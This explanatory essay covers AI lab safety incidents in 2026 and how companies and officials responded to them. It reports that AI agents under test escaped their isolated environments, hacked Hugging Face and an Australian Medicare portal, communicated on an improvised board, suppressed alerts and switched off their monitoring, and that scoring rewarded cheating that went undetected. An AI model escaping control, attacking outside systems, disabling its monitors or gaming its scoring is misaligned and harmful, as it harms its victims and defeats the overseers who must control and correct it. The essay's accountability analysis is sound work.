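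Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This was one of the main reasons to think Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. Anthropic removed the promise in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

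Anthropic argued that the world may become less safe if a careful company stops alone while less careful ones continue. It replaced the pledge with published safety plans and regular reports on risk. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

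In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping one on paper that nobody intends to honour. The published reports also give outsiders something to examine. But the change, which the newsletter Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), gives people good reason to ask whether an AI company would keep a new voluntary promise if doing so meant falling behind.

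### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026. In July, agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

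According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not yet know whose agent it was, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. There is little sign that OpenAI delayed once it knew. It is more troubling that, by its own account, OpenAI only learned it had lost control after Hugging Face reported the attack.

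OpenAI had received warnings of its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

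These are failures of competence, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them. On 29 September, The New York Times reported, based on messages it had seen, that two employees, whom it did not name, had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the passage in which executives reply that the tests must go ahead quickly so that the models can come out on time. If the account is right, OpenAI's leaders had heard the concern and put the schedule first, which is more serious than a failure of competence.

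OpenAI also changed its explanation. On its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had used improper strategies to solve hard tasks. It added details too, such as the agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services. The blogger Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not a failure if companies date them, because readers can then see what each company knew and when. That seems right, since a company that could never revise its first account would have a strong reason to say nothing until it was certain.

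The victims were fairly forgiving. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, though he called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" on CBS News (2026). Public officials were less forgiving. Fifteen states asked the company for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California eventually sued.

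California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 cases public. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI hid incidents, because the larger count might include agents that left their test environment but affected nobody, while the public cases might be only those that affected outsiders. OpenAI could clarify the difference by publishing the full list with its definitions. California complains that the company has refused to give it that kind of detail, but no court has yet tested the claim.

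According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI also said it had published detailed reports and was cooperating with the attorney general.

### Anthropic's own breaches

OpenAI was right that it was not the only company with this problem. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Meta made a similar admission in the following weeks.

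Anthropic reported its breaches itself, which counts in its favour. But it did so after OpenAI's disclosure, when every AI company could expect questions about its own tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have looked for the breaches or announced them. The news was also awkward because, when Anthropic was warning about Mythos Preview in April, its own tests were letting models reach other people's computers.

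### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The Medicare case is the clearest example of late disclosure because the Australian parliament has published almost 100 pages of related correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.

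| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to the latest date by which OpenAI's security team had recorded it, 12 August | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days |

For most of the first stage, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs. In the second stage, it knew about the breach but didn't tell the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is understandable, but the flaw in the portal remained open to anyone else who found it, because the agency didn't know it needed repair.

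Both sides contributed to the last delay. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw was real. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information.

Kwon apologised to Australians at the hearing, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to attend. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the committee's chair calls the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. OpenAI deserves credit for doing so, but this also means Australians had been relying entirely on the company to report itself. Anthropic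 told the same inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites.

In an August survey by JWS Research, conducted before the Medicare breach was public, 44% of Australians surveyed saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity. The survey can serve as a baseline if JWS Research repeats the question.

### Recklessness or dangerous autonomy?

Marcus thinks the incidents show "greedy" management rather than rogue machines, since the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, argues much the same. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" for the world. Bonta and OpenAI each have an interest in their own description,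 because Bonta needs to show that OpenAI was negligent, and OpenAI looks less culpable if a hard scientific problem was partly the cause.

There is strong evidence of carelessness. OpenAI deliberately left out of its experimental models the safeguards it puts in public ones, and it let the evaluation continue after an alarm. Its scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent unable to answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or OpenAI caught it cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*.

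A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and that an honest failure and a detected cheat both earn 0. If cheating goes unnoticed with probability *q*, it earns *q* points on average, which beats honesty however small *q* is. If the examiner instead takes away *c* points for a detected cheat, the average becomes

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *c*

and cheating is worse than an honest failure only if *c* is greater than *q* / (1 − *q*). When half of all cheating goes unnoticed, the penalty has to exceed 1 point. When 90% goes unnoticed, it has to exceed 9. An engineer can set a penalty in an afternoon, but finding the cheats is harder, because companies run tens of thousands of such exercises at once and rely on other AI models to watch them.

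Hugging Face's own engineers saw no sign of malice in the agent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. This is equally consistent with Marcus's view that the agents were only doing their task and with the theory of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require malice.

Recklessness and dangerous autonomy are therefore compatible explanations. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is reckless because the tiger is dangerous. California's complaint likewise calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. If that description is wrong, the case for recklessness is much weaker.

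If carelessness is the main cause, incidents should become rare once companies pay for proper monitoring and act on alarms, but if the models are becoming too capable for the usual precautions, incidents should continue even at careful companies. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta show that OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation, although all three companies are under pressure to release new models quickly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a more worrying discovery that OpenAI reported in early October: agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Ordinary care is less reassuring if agents can disable their own monitoring, although someone has to give them the access to do so.

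### What developers made of it

Most of the evidence about developers' reactions comes from a few people who write in public. Simon Willison, whose weblog many programmers read, files his notes on the break-in under "accidental cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026), a label that suggests he takes the harm seriously but sees it as an accident. The technology chief of Modal, a computing service that the agents also used, pointed out that a customer had left an opening and that Modal's own isolation had held. Engineers typically respond to a failure this way, by looking for the fault that allowed it. These responses can't show what most developers think, and national polls found no clear change in public opinion.

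The incidents gave developers reason to take the warnings more seriously and to trust the companies' assurances less. OpenAI had warned for years that AI might carry out cyberattacks, and its own agents then did so, which makes the warnings harder to dismiss as advertising. It had also promised secure test environments, and those failed.

Some people will still hear the phrase "warning shot" as a sales pitch. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), Altman complained at a New York Times conference in November that people accuse OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture if it talks about precautions, and beg it not to kill everyone if it talks only about progress. He has a point, but the California lawsuit is about whether OpenAI told the truth and supervised its tests, which a company can do whatever tone it takes about the future.

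### The October firings

OpenAI damaged its reputation for candour again at the start of October, when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that examined it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up or for working with outsiders.

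Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the published facts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. OpenAI denied retaliating against anyone for raising safety concerns and referred to a "significant breach of trust". Companies do have secrets to protect, and safety researchers can mishandle them.

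Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, as he expected given OpenAI's record. That record includes the 2024 exit agreements, which used employees' shares to keep them quiet. Even if OpenAI was justified in firing the researchers, remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an outside evaluator something awkward, which would make the company's later promises of openness less credible.

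### Which repairs can outsiders check?

| Step | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigations, August 2026 | Published findings, against the victim's own records | That the investigators saw everything relevant |
| Paused training | Almost nothing | What stopped, and for how long |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | That the model is not on sale | The test results and any use inside OpenAI |
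| Embedded evaluators, November 2026 | Published reports | Redacted passages, and whatever the evaluators couldn't see |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Whether companies appoint auditors | Whether the auditors' findings change anything |

The August investigations are the most convincing step so far. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack. METR's report described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, about 700 of which took part. Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Because each company has its own records, it is much harder for either to leave out something important. But OpenAI decided whom to invite and what to show them, and most of its other incidents have had no comparable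 inquiry.

Outsiders can learn much less from a pause in training. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and later announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. Reports disagree about its date. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) appeared in September and traced the wider pause to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access, but Financiarul dates the announcement to the weekend before 16 October. Pausing is expensive, so it is some evidence of sincerity, but outsiders can't see whether a data centre is training a model or doing other work. OpenAI said on 18 November that it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This addresses the summer's failure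 more directly than a pause does, though outsiders can't yet confirm it either.

OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anyone can confirm that the model is not on sale, and the lost revenue makes the decision more credible than a statement of concern. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by its users, but the company's own tests can still cause harm. A model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

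As with the promise of 2023, outsiders cannot readily check other claims OpenAI has made about the resources it gives to safety. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now spends a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on making models behave as intended. Altman said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work. Both claims could be true, and both efforts valuable. But OpenAI still publishes no figures on how it uses its computing power, so if the percentage falls next year, outsiders will again have to learn of it from departing employees.

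### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar commitment. OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their makers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will examine models during training.

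The evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and source code, and they will publish their findings, which is far more than the public has had before. A good evaluator with access to the training system might, for example, catch scoring that rewards cheating before it causes an attack.

The arrangement is still less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI can also remove confidential information from reports before publication. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators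 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The restriction on conversations matters most. In June, someone who read only the official test results might have missed that two employees had reportedly complained about monitoring. An evaluator who could chat to staff over lunch would have been more likely to hear about the complaints. That is less likely now that evaluators can speak only to approved contacts and three safety researchers have recently left.

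Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention the stronger pledge of 12 September. If OpenAI lets that pledge lapse without saying so, it will have behaved worse than Anthropic, which at least announced in February that it was dropping a promise.

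Outside evaluators have already published findings that a company might have preferred to keep private. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its development of new models considerably, and the report led to calls for regulation. More such reports would increase trust a good deal, since they would show readers that evaluators who are given access still publish unwelcome findings.

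### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The White House accord commits its signatories to internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September. It is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment. One advantage over a private pledge is that rivals made the same promise at the same time. The fear of falling behind, which Anthropic gave as its reason in February, is weaker if everyone accepts the same requirements. However, a signatory can still leave if others cheat.

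A legal duty to report incidents would be harder to abandon. California's SB 53 already requires the largest companies to report serious ones, and Australia is considering a similar rule for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The California lawsuit might produce more information than either, since a court can order a company to hand over documents that it refused to give an investigator. Bonta has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and the company would face penalties for breaking such an order.

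Kwon's promise to notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information, is unusually easy to test, because the affected organisation knows when it was notified and an investigator can ask when OpenAI first recorded the incident. In the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between that first record and the notification.
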